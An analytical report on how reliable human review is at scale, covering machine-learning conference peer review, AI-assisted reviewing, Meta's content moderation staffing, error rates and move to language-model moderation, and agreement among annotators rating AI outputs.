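ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, so researchers can study every year of its growth. But they have to estimate what a second committee would have decided.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, a period in which annual submissions rose about 24-fold. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted that the committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, so it may overstate how consistent committees are. Adding some chance to the final decision raised the prediction to 25.7%.

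Simulated disagreement with two reviewers per paper rose from 23.0% in 2017 to 30.3% in 2025. About two-thirds of the upward trend disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers, most of which any committee would have rejected, and the remainder could be due to chance. ICLR also went from about three reviews per paper to four in 2021. Huang found no reliable trend when using the actual number of reviews in each year. The extra reviews may have helped keep the conference's decisions stable, but they required about a third more reading per paper.

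Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. Using the scores reviewers gave before discussing each paper, they estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458.

At least until 2025, the cause was not that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. The correlation between two recorded scores is roughly

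variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance among reviews of one paper)

which gives

2023: 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27) = 0.24

2025: 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05) = 0.19

These values are a little lower than the correlations between underlying opinions because the review form allows only a few scores. Reviews of the same paper became slightly less scattered, but the differences between papers shrank by a third. Either the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores. Either way, more papers ended up near the cutoff, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the result. Reviewers of AI output could face the same difficulty if most answers become decent and few stand out.

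In 2027 ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four, and by early November papers had about 3.1 reviews each, down from 3.9 the year before. In simulations based on first-round scores, the chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in 2027. Most of the last year's decline in accuracy came from the coarser scale and the missing reviews. At three hours per review, replacing the missing reviews would take about 50 working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

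These findings are compatible with the NeurIPS result. NeurIPS compared decisions made after discussion, and its second experiment predated the period that Arbuzov and colleagues studied. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in ICLR's final scores from 2018 to 2025. However, final scores may make reviewers look more reliable than they are. During ICLR 2025, the correlation between reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it, and nearly all the score changes were upward. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes without giving the reviewers any new information, agreement rose but the list of selected papers got worse. The simulation leaves out the mistakes that real discussions can correct. But at NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion barely increased agreement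 between the committees.

Duplicate review can also miss differences in standards between research fields, because both committees for a paper come from the same field and may share its standard. Xu and colleagues looked for such differences in 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. Those topics are extremes, and the median gap between two topics at that score in 2026 was about 6 percentage points. Area chairs may have had good reasons that don't appear in the scores, such as knowing that reviewers in one field score harshly. A company that divides reviewers into specialist teams could have the same problem, and calibration within each team would not reveal it.

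### Would fewer papers mean better reviews?

If heavy loads make reviewers less reliable, a conference could improve its decisions by reviewing fewer papers. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, model a lottery in which authors volunteer to let the conference reject some papers at random before review. Some authors would enter, the model predicts, if they cared enough about the quality of published research. The benefit depends on the assumption that

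noise = baseline noise × (share of papers reviewed)^β

Tang and colleagues set β to 8, so removing 10% of papers cuts noise by 57%. Their fit to ICLR's scores gives a β of about 0.06, which implies a cut of only 0.6%. They chose the high value to illustrate the mechanism and regard the fitted value as a lower bound, because ICLR added reviews per paper as it grew. But at ICLR's estimated noise level and an acceptance rate of 32%, a lottery that every author entered would improve the accepted list only if β were above 20. ICLR's records therefore give little reason to think such a lottery would help there.

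### AI feedback and AI-written reviews

Conferences have also tried using AI to improve reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for possible feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. It posted feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each.

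Reviewers then revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by about 14 more words on average than those in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. These results suggest that authors received more useful comments, but not necessarily that reviewers found more errors.

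AAAI-26, another AI conference, added an AI-written review to the human reviews of every paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than $1 each. One more human review of each paper would have taken about 34 working years, again at three hours per review.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, but 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and the AI reviews were clearly labelled, so people's views about AI may have affected their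 ratings.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. The papers and human reviews came from a service that pays experts to comment on academics' drafts. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers constructed and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

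This is good evidence that AI can now write better comments on a draft than well-paid experts do. It is weaker evidence that AI can judge whether a journal should publish a paper, because the service only asked its reviewers to help authors revise. A test by Carnegie Mellon University gave a more modest result. Expert scientists judged each point in the reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since GPT-5.2 is an older model and the test compared it with the best of the human reviewers.

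None of these trials had two AI-assisted committees judge the same papers, so it is unclear whether AI makes a conference's decisions more consistent. Two committees that relied on the same system could agree more often just because they would miss the same flaws.

### How checking AI output differs

Peer review is only a partial guide to how people check AI output. A conference accepts roughly the best quarter or third of its papers, so reviewers would have to reject most of them even if all were sound, whereas someone checking AI-written contracts can approve every one that meets the standard. Where the standard is clear, as it often is for reported attacks, people checking AI output should agree more often than NeurIPS reviewers do. The conference figures are probably a better guide to how often people agree on matters of taste.

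Conference reviewers also review only a handful of papers, spending hours on each, and authors can reply before the committee decides. A moderator may judge hundreds of posts a day without hearing from the people who wrote them. The conference experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effects of boredom or hurry, which could make large moderation teams less accurate even if size alone does not.

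Growth may be harder to manage outside conferences. NeurIPS took seven years to grow fivefold, and in 2021 it had four months between its submission deadline and its decisions. A company whose AI output grew fivefold in a few months would have far less time to adjust, and it would have new items to review every day.

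## Content moderation on large platforms

Facebook's team of content reviewers grew from 12 people in 2009 to about 15,000 in 2020, much faster than any academic conference. Most of the reviewers in 2020 worked for outside contractors. The company, now called Meta, has disclosed enough figures for outsiders to estimate how many posts its reviewers judged and how often they were wrong. However, the best-known estimates combine figures from different years that count different things, and none shows whether the team's growth made reviewers less accurate.

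### From 12 reviewers to 15,000

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) traced the company's staffing through public statements and interviews. The 2009 user count comes from *The Impossible Job*, a long Vice investigation from August 2018.

| Year | Reviewers | Users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 12 | 120 million | 10 million |
| 2013 | About 1,000 | Over 1 billion | 1 million |
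| 2016 | 4,500 | 1.7 billion | 378,000 |
| 2020 | 15,000 | 2.5 billion | 167,000 |

Facebook began outsourcing moderation to contractors around 2010, when user reports overwhelmed its own staff. In May 2017 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would add 3,000 reviewers, for a total of 7,500. Users had recently posted violent videos that stayed up for hours, including one from Thailand that was viewed about 370,000 times. Facebook was therefore hiring partly to respond faster, so a larger team did not necessarily judge more items. By 2020 the team had doubled. At that time, about 10,000 people reviewed content for YouTube and Google's other products, and Twitter had about 1,500 moderators.

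Even 15,000 people could look at only a small part of what Facebook removed. In the first quarter of 2020, the company took down 1.9 billion pieces of spam and 1.7 billion fake accounts, and removed or covered 107.5 million other pieces of content. The spam alone came to about 21 million pieces a day, so software must have handled nearly all of it.

### How many items did each person judge?

A common estimate that Facebook's reviewers handled about three million items a day, or 200 each for a team of 15,000, combines figures from different times. Barrett derived the three million from a February 2017 letter in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook reviewed over 100 million pieces of content every month. The company had about 4,500 reviewers then. In 2018 it gave lower figures for review volume, to Vice and in a note by Zuckerberg that survives in a file of the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare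 and Sport (2020).

| Date | Items reviewed | Reviewers | Items per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Over 100 million a month | 4,500 | 730 |
| August 2018 | Over 10 million a week | 7,500 | 190 |
| November 2018 | Over 2 million a day | Unknown share of 30,000 staff | 67 if all were reviewers, 133 if half were |
| Common estimate | 3 million a day (from 2017) | 15,000 (from 2020) | 200 |

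Between the first two rows, the team grew by two-thirds and its output per person seems to have fallen by about three-quarters. The rows probably count different things, so this drop may not reflect coordination costs. A moderator who works 225 days a year would have to judge nearly 1,200 items per working day to average 730 a day over the whole year. Moderators reported lower numbers even for quick decisions, so the 100 million probably included items that software settled.

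Christopher Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, told Barrett that he judged 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, and as many as 1,000 when the queue backed up. His managers expected each item to take 30 to 60 seconds. Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas. Another Dublin moderator, Valera Zaicev, checked possible threats and hate speech from former Soviet countries in several languages. His target was 60 to 80 items a day at first and 350 later. Fact-checking is slower. PolitiFact, which Facebook paid to check claims, assigned four reporters to Facebook posts, and they completed 20 to 25 checks a week.

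A reviewer who averages 200 items a day over the whole year has to judge about 325 on each working day. Days off therefore explain part of the gap between 200 and Gray's 600 to 800, but his pace was still about twice that of the average reviewer on a working day. Differences between queues could explain the rest. If 40% of reviewers judged 700 items a day and 60% judged 75, the average would be 325 with no time lost to coordination. The average could also be about the same if everyone worked at Gray's pace but spent half the day on training, audits, disputes and second reviews. Second reviews lower the average because they take time without adding new items to the count.

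The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Facebook probably has enough data to do so, since its QUEST simulator used reviewers' logged hours and the time they spent on each job.

### Ten per cent wrong, or one per cent?

Vice reported in August 2018 that Facebook aimed for an error rate below 1%. At 10 million items a week, a 1% error rate would mean about 14,000 mistakes a day. Three months later, Zuckerberg wrote that review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, "depending on the type of content".

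Barrett multiplied Zuckerberg's 10% error rate by three million items to get 300,000 mistakes a day. Using Zuckerberg's own count from the same note, just over two million items, would give about 200,000. Either total could be too high, because Zuckerberg's qualification doesn't make clear whether 10% was an average or applied only to difficult kinds of content. The error rate also doesn't separate harmful posts that reviewers left up from harmless ones they removed.

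Meta's figures for 2025 again put the error rate at about one in ten. According to a Meta report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. The 2018 figure covers reviewers' decisions to remove posts or leave them up, whereas the 2025 figures cover only removals, including those by software, so the similar rates do not show that accuracy failed to improve over the seven years.

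The error rate among removals can differ greatly from the error rate among all decisions. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. They remove 90 of those and 10 harmless posts, so 10% of their 100 removals are wrong. Including the 10 rule-breaking posts they missed, they made 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 2%.

Errors can also rise for reasons unrelated to reviewers. Meta reported that in late 2025 a software bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

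### Rules, audits and language teams

Facebook's first moderators worked from a single page of rules and removed whatever made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who led content policy from 2010 to 2013, told Vice that the company had tested whether moderators could use their own judgment. Two moderators who judged the same posts independently often disagreed. Willner replaced the page with a 15,000-word guide.

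The policy team, which had more than 100 people by 2020, later tried to reduce most decisions to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The guidelines on violent images, for example, listed 18 types of content to remove, including visible internal organs. Detailed rules can make reviewers' decisions more consistent without making them correct. In a 2018 training manual, Facebook told moderators to leave up an image that called being transgender a mental disorder, because it did not depict a person. The company later told them to remove the image.

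To keep these detailed rules up to date, Facebook staff from 11 offices met twice a month to discuss policy changes, and the company revised its training material on hate speech more than 20 times in five months. That is about one revision a week, far fewer than the ten notes a day for the earlier hypothetical team of 2,000. But hate speech was only one policy area, and some revisions required retraining. Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, said the company had to weigh each new exception against the extra mistakes it might cause.

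Auditors checked samples of moderators' decisions, and Facebook generally expected its contractors' sites to reach 98% accuracy. An auditor could mark a decision as an error even if the moderator had been right to remove the post, because moderators also had to choose the correct reason from a long list. One moderator told Vice that colleagues could argue for days about which reason to choose for a post that plainly contained a slur. Facebook used the reasons to track what it was removing and to train its software, but it began recording them only in 2017.

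Moderators could dispute an auditor's verdict, and many did. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a contractor's site in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his supposed errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator who first scored 94% would reach the 98% target. Gray and another Dublin moderator said they lost their jobs after their scores fell to the mid-90s, so moderators had good reason to spend time on disputes. The final scores measured agreement with an auditor after these disputes, which may explain how sites could aim for 98% while Zuckerberg reported an error rate above 10%.

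Facebook spread moderation over more than 20 sites, with large hubs in India, Ireland and the Philippines. Using contractors let the company move moderators quickly, for example when unrest in Hong Kong and Iran led to more reports. But moderators could end up far from subject experts. Zaicev spent his first year in Facebook's own Dublin building, where he could consult its regional experts. After he moved to a contractor's building two miles away, his target rose more than fourfold, and his supervisors knew little about the region's slurs or terrorist groups. He told Barrett that the quality of decisions fell.

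Barrett relied on former moderators for such accounts, and several of them were suing Facebook or considering it. Facebook refused to let him visit its moderation sites and told him that most ran smoothly. Zaicev's target, supervisors and access to experts all changed at once, so even if he was right, his experience isn't enough to establish which change caused the damage.

A large team can also lack reviewers for a particular language. In 2020 Facebook's moderators together understood more than 50 languages, while the platform supported over 100. During the ethnic cleansing of Myanmar's Rohingya minority, Facebook employed thousands of reviewers worldwide, but only a few spoke Burmese. The company later brought in more than 100 Burmese speakers. Hiring more English-language reviewers would have improved the worldwide ratio of reviewers to users without helping Myanmar.

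Moderators also left often. One told Vice that hardly anyone stayed a full year, and Barrett heard that few lasted more than a year or two. If the average stay was one year, a team of 15,000 would have had to train about 290 new moderators every week. The work drove some people out. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that disturbing content had damaged their mental health.

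### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic forced Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to send most of their moderators home. The companies feared privacy and security breaches if people reviewed posts remotely, so they used software to decide more cases without human review. Facebook assigned some of its own employees to the most sensitive material, such as posts about suicide and child exploitation. A small number of its contractors' moderators had returned to their offices by early May.

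All three companies warned that software would remove too much, and Facebook's soon did. It flagged posts by volunteers who were making masks for doctors and nurses, apparently misclassifying them as attempts to profit from the virus. The warnings are fairly good evidence that human reviewers were still preventing mistakes in 2020, since the companies had little to gain from admitting the weakness of their software.

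Losing reviewers probably affected some kinds of content more than others. Of the content Facebook acted on in the first quarter of 2020, software flagged 99.5% of the child nudity and exploitation before any user reported it, and 88.8% of the hate speech, but only 15.6% of the bullying and harassment. Facebook may still have needed reviewers for the categories with high percentages, because software can flag a post and leave the decision to a person.

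Appeals are an unreliable guide to mistakes when a platform lacks reviewers. Someone has to hear an appeal, so the platform may reverse fewer removals just when it makes more wrong ones. Facebook also changed its rules during the pandemic and began to remove false cures and conspiracy theories about the virus more aggressively. In December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expressed regret about how much pandemic content the company had removed, according to The Hill's *Meta says harmless content is mistakenly taken down 'too often'*. Some of those removals may have been correct under the new rules.

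### What disputes and EU reports can measure

Appeals Centre Europe, the independent body that hears disputes about social media decisions, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases in which it could review the content. The figure covers 2,907 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove content, 63% of decisions to leave it up and 35% of account suspensions.

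These cases are not a random sample. Almost half concerned reported hate speech that a platform had left up, and three campaign groups brought over a third of the reviewed cases. Platforms also influenced which cases the Centre could review. In another 7,378 cases, the Centre never received the content and found for the user by default. Adding these default decisions to the 59% would give an apparent error rate of 88%, which would mostly measure platforms' failure to hand over material.

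A 59% rate of justified disputes is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. Suppose platforms make a million decisions and get 1% wrong. If people dispute a tenth of the wrong decisions and 0.07% of the right ones, about 59% of disputes will be justified. The result would be the same if platforms got 10% of decisions wrong and people disputed 1% of the wrong decisions and 0.077% of the right ones. The Centre's cases are more useful for finding weak spots, such as the Slovak hate speech that one group reported. The Centre disagreed with platforms in 84% of that group's cases.

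EU transparency reports cover far more decisions, but they don't provide a consistent measure of staffing or accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that X, Facebook and Instagram all reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but recorded the corresponding actions in the EU's database as not fully automated. Estimates of human decisions per moderator could therefore differ widely between the platforms' reports and the database. Comparing staff with users is also risky because user counts can exceed the population, as when YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

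### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Appeals can show that a platform's error rate is at least a certain size, but not exactly what it is. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, prove this with a short argument in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*.

Let D be the number of removals in some category and period, F the number that were wrong under the platform's own rules, and R the number that the platform reversed after an appeal. By reversing a removal, the platform concedes that it was wrong. The reversed removals are therefore a subset of the wrong ones, so

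R ≤ F

and the share of removals that were wrong is at least R / D. In Agarwal and colleagues' invented example, a platform makes one million removals and reverses 47,000. At least 4.7% of its removals were then wrong. If it had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it broke that promise.

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes. That is a serious problem for estimating the total number of errors, but the minimum remains valid, though it becomes less informative if fewer people appeal and R falls. A platform can also check whether it has kept its promise before all the appeals have arrived. In the example, the count passes 30,000, breaking the 3% promise, once about 64% of the eventual reversals have come in.

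Some reversals may not be real admissions of error. A platform might restore a post out of goodwill, or because the user supplied new evidence. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

The example's conclusion holds as long as ε is below

1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

The proof also requires that every counted reversal be of a removal in D and that both reviews apply the same rules. It doesn't work for a platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt. Under similar conditions, the number of posts that a platform first left up and then removed after a confirmed report is a minimum for its number of misses.

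Meta's EU transparency report for Facebook, cited earlier, allows a rough version of this calculation for the first half of 2025. Facebook removed ordinary user content 23.8 million times and restored 786,034 pieces after complaints, so at least 3.3% of the removals were wrong if the conditions held. They may not have held, since some of the restored posts had probably been removed before the period began. The result is consistent with Meta's worldwide estimate that about a tenth of removals are mistakes. A much lower minimum would not have shown that mistakes were rare, because a platform that makes appeals difficult will reverse few removals however many mistakes it makes.

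Agarwal and colleagues point out that comparing reversals with an internal audit reveals little about the quality of moderation. Suppose an audit's upper limit for wrongful removals is 2%, but the platform has already reversed 4.7% of removals. If the conditions for the proof hold, the audit's limit must be too low. But if such limits are correct 95% of the time, reversals can exceed them at most 5% of the time, whether moderation is good or terrible.

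EU law requires platforms to publish their accuracy, but it doesn't define accuracy or require them to set a target in advance, which makes the figures difficult for outsiders to check. Meta bases its EU measure of automated errors on reversed decisions, so comparing the measure with reversals wouldn't independently test it.

### Did the size of the team matter?

Facebook's records don't include an error rate measured the same way before and after its expansion. In December 2017, when it had about 7,500 reviewers or was hiring towards that number, the news organisation ProPublica asked it to explain 49 moderation decisions that readers thought were wrong, and the company admitted 22 were mistakes. Zuckerberg's estimate of more than 10% came a year later, and Meta's estimate for removals came in 2025. These figures don't form a trend because ProPublica's covers a sample of complaints, Zuckerberg's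 covers reviewers' decisions, and Meta's includes removals by software.

Some evidence suggests that size was not the main problem. Moderators often disagreed in Willner's time, when the team was small. Willner also told Barrett that the original dozen did not feel overwhelmed, because most users were students or recent graduates, like the moderators. As Facebook grew, it gained users from many more cultures, hired reviewers at distant sites and gave them far more complicated rules. Any of these changes could have made decisions less consistent even if the number of reviewers had stayed the same.

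The Appeals Centre's figures also give reason for caution when comparing companies. When it reviewed content that platforms had left up, it disagreed with 71% of Instagram's decisions and 55% of Facebook's. Both platforms belong to the same company, and in 2020 they shared 15,000 reviewers. A gap of 16 percentage points can therefore arise from differences in content or in who complains, even when team size is the same.

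Barrett recommended doubling Facebook's team to 30,000 so that moderators could spend longer on difficult decisions. That might well have reduced errors if the number of posts had stayed the same, because each moderator would have had half as many to review. It would have worked less well if the company had used the extra people to review more posts, which Rosen warned against. To isolate the effect of team size, Facebook could have given the same random sample of posts to small and large teams with the same rules, training and time per post. No platform is known to have published such a test.

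### Language models take over half the requests

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and use more advanced AI to enforce its rules (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

In Meta's early tests, one AI system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Others found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. That could relieve one of the worst shortages in human moderation, although Meta gave no accuracy figures for individual languages. The company said people would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals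 against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

By late June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would otherwise have gone to Meta's human reviewers. The Financial Times reported this, citing people familiar with the plans, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report. Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

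Those average gains are modest. If people were wrong in 10% of cases, a 13% reduction would lower the error rate to 8.7%. The larger change is in cost and capacity, since the move could save Meta billions of dollars and a language model can work on a backlog at any hour. The test results also depend on how Meta decided which answers were correct. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. A test that used similar decisions as its answer key would not reveal those mistakes.

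Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. Human reviewers still usually handled users' appeals, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If that continues, humans will still check at least some of the models' decisions on appeal.

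Agarwal and colleagues, writing later in the year, describe a further stage in which software decides almost every eligible case unless the law requires a person to decide, and people mainly measure how well the software performs. Measuring performance may require far fewer reviewers, because a random sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of posts. But those reviewers often share a rulebook and training with the system they check, so they may miss the same errors.

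Using language models to handle easy posts will make human error rates harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers receive 80 easy posts, of which they get 5% wrong, and 20 hard ones, of which they get 30% wrong. Their overall error rate is 10%. If a language model takes 50 of the easy posts, the reviewers' error rate on the remaining 50 will be 15%. A smaller team would then appear less accurate than the larger one it replaced, even though nobody has become worse at the job.

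## Annotation workforces that judge AI outputs

AI companies also need people to judge answers for training and testing their models. They often buy these judgments from contractors, who now include many lawyers, doctors and engineers and are organised less permanently than Meta's moderators. In 2022 the people rating answers for OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on roughly 60% to 80% of comparisons, and recent groups of professionals agree about as often. Published figures don't show agreement falling as groups of reviewers get larger. The clearer difficulties with larger groups are finding qualified people, training them and keeping their standards consistent.

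### From small teams to marketplaces

Some projects train their own small teams of raters. Others use crowdwork platforms such as Prolific or hire an outsourcing firm. Contractor marketplaces, which recruit professionals and assign them to AI companies' projects, have become a major source of expert judgments. One of them, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

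Mercor began in 2023 by matching software engineers with employers, but changed course after AI developers kept asking it for professionals to produce training data. 凤凰网 links this demand to a weakness of simple ratings, which had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. No program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can check code, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria that people or software can use to score an answer.

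A writer using the pseudonym Katya told 凤凰网 that she joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics for one such project. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager announced a few days later that it was over. Her next offer required her to attend an induction 45 minutes after signing. Starting and stopping projects at short notice lets AI companies change direction quickly, but a project that ends days after newcomers join wastes whatever they have learned about its standard.

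Senior reviewers often check the work of junior ones. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical AI, 135 physicians worked in two independent groups, and one chief physician carried out 1,857 quality-control actions. If each action took five minutes, the total would be about 155 hours.

Pay varies widely. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a job listing that closed in December 2025, offered $14 an hour for rating search content. At GlobalLogic, a contractor whose employees rate answers for Google, generalist raters without promotions earned $16 to $19.57 an hour and "super raters" earned $20 to $30, according to a workers' survey published by the Alphabet Workers Union. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that, at the top of the market, recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour.

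Platforms advertise very different pay for similar expert work. On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Workers may earn less than these rates suggest. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems US data workers face.

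Time limits differ as much as pay. One Google rater at first had 30 minutes per task, but later had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, according to a Guardian report quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. At 250 words a minute, reading a 500-word answer would take two of those three minutes.

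*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compared AI work with that of a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If graders made each comparison separately, testing one model would have taken longer than one person's 1,800-hour working year.

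### Agreement in 2022 and now

OpenAI's InstructGPT project helped establish the practice of training chatbots on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 40 contractors screened with a test. These contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the test agreed on about 77%. Screening therefore did not visibly raise agreement, though it may have improved the judgments in other ways.

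Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and let them use their own sense of what was helpful. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so all these figures show considerable disagreement.

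Experienced professionals don't clearly agree with each other more often. The graders in GDPval had at least four years' experience in their occupation and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz, but they agreed only 71% of the time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared AI-written legal work, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66% of cases.

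| Project | Reviewers | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Contractors with one another | 73% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
| GDPval, 2025 | Professionals in 44 occupations | Professionals with one another | 71% |
| JudgmentBench, 2026 | 51 lawyers | Each lawyer with the majority of the others | 66% |

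These percentages don't show a trend, because the professionals judged longer and more specialised work than the contractors of 2022, and the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers they were compared on. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. GDPval graders took more than an hour, but they had to open reference files and compare finished presentations, spreadsheets and videos.

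Physicians who grade AI answers also disagree often. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who had decided whether answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on

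2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35%

of cases. The kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, not far above the 0.3 of the NeurIPS committees.

Correcting for chance can also change which task looks harder. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged comments that people and AI systems had made on research papers. Two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. After correcting for chance, agreement was slightly lower on correctness (kappa 0.28) than on significance (0.31). Chance explains much of the gap in raw agreement because most comments were correct, and significance had three possible ratings instead of two.

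Many studies of professional work report scores instead of choices. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three people grade the same answers to business cases on each of ten assignments. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), by contrast, graders using a detailed rubric had a correlation of 0.986. They ranked the work almost identically, but they could still differ over what counts as a pass, because one grader could give every answer ten points less than another without lowering the correlation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, lists human agreement from moderate to high, using several measures that can't be compared directly.

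Rubrics may help less than their growing use suggests. Yang and colleagues had an AI system write legal work at three intended levels of quality, and lawyers either compared two pieces or scored each against a rubric written by legal experts. Rankings from the pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, but rankings from rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Scoring also took more than twice as long.

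The comparisons were less accurate than that suggests. The better work was usually longer, and about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for it was associated with length. Lawyers who all favour longer answers will agree with one another even when the extra text adds nothing. Rubrics also have uses that a bare preference doesn't, such as showing a developer which part of an answer failed. In FrontierFinance, giving an AI grader the rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63.

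### Does a larger pool agree less?

A larger pool need not agree less. Agreement between pairs is an average, so adding people who judge much like the existing team leaves it about the same. It falls if the newcomers are worse trained or hold different views. Suppose that a team of 40 agrees on 75% of items, and the company adds 40 people who agree with anyone on only 60%. The enlarged team has 3,160 pairs, of which only 780 consist of two original members, so average agreement becomes

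(780 × 75% + 2,380 × 60%) / 3,160 = 64%

A manager might blame the team's size for this fall, but better recruits would have prevented it.

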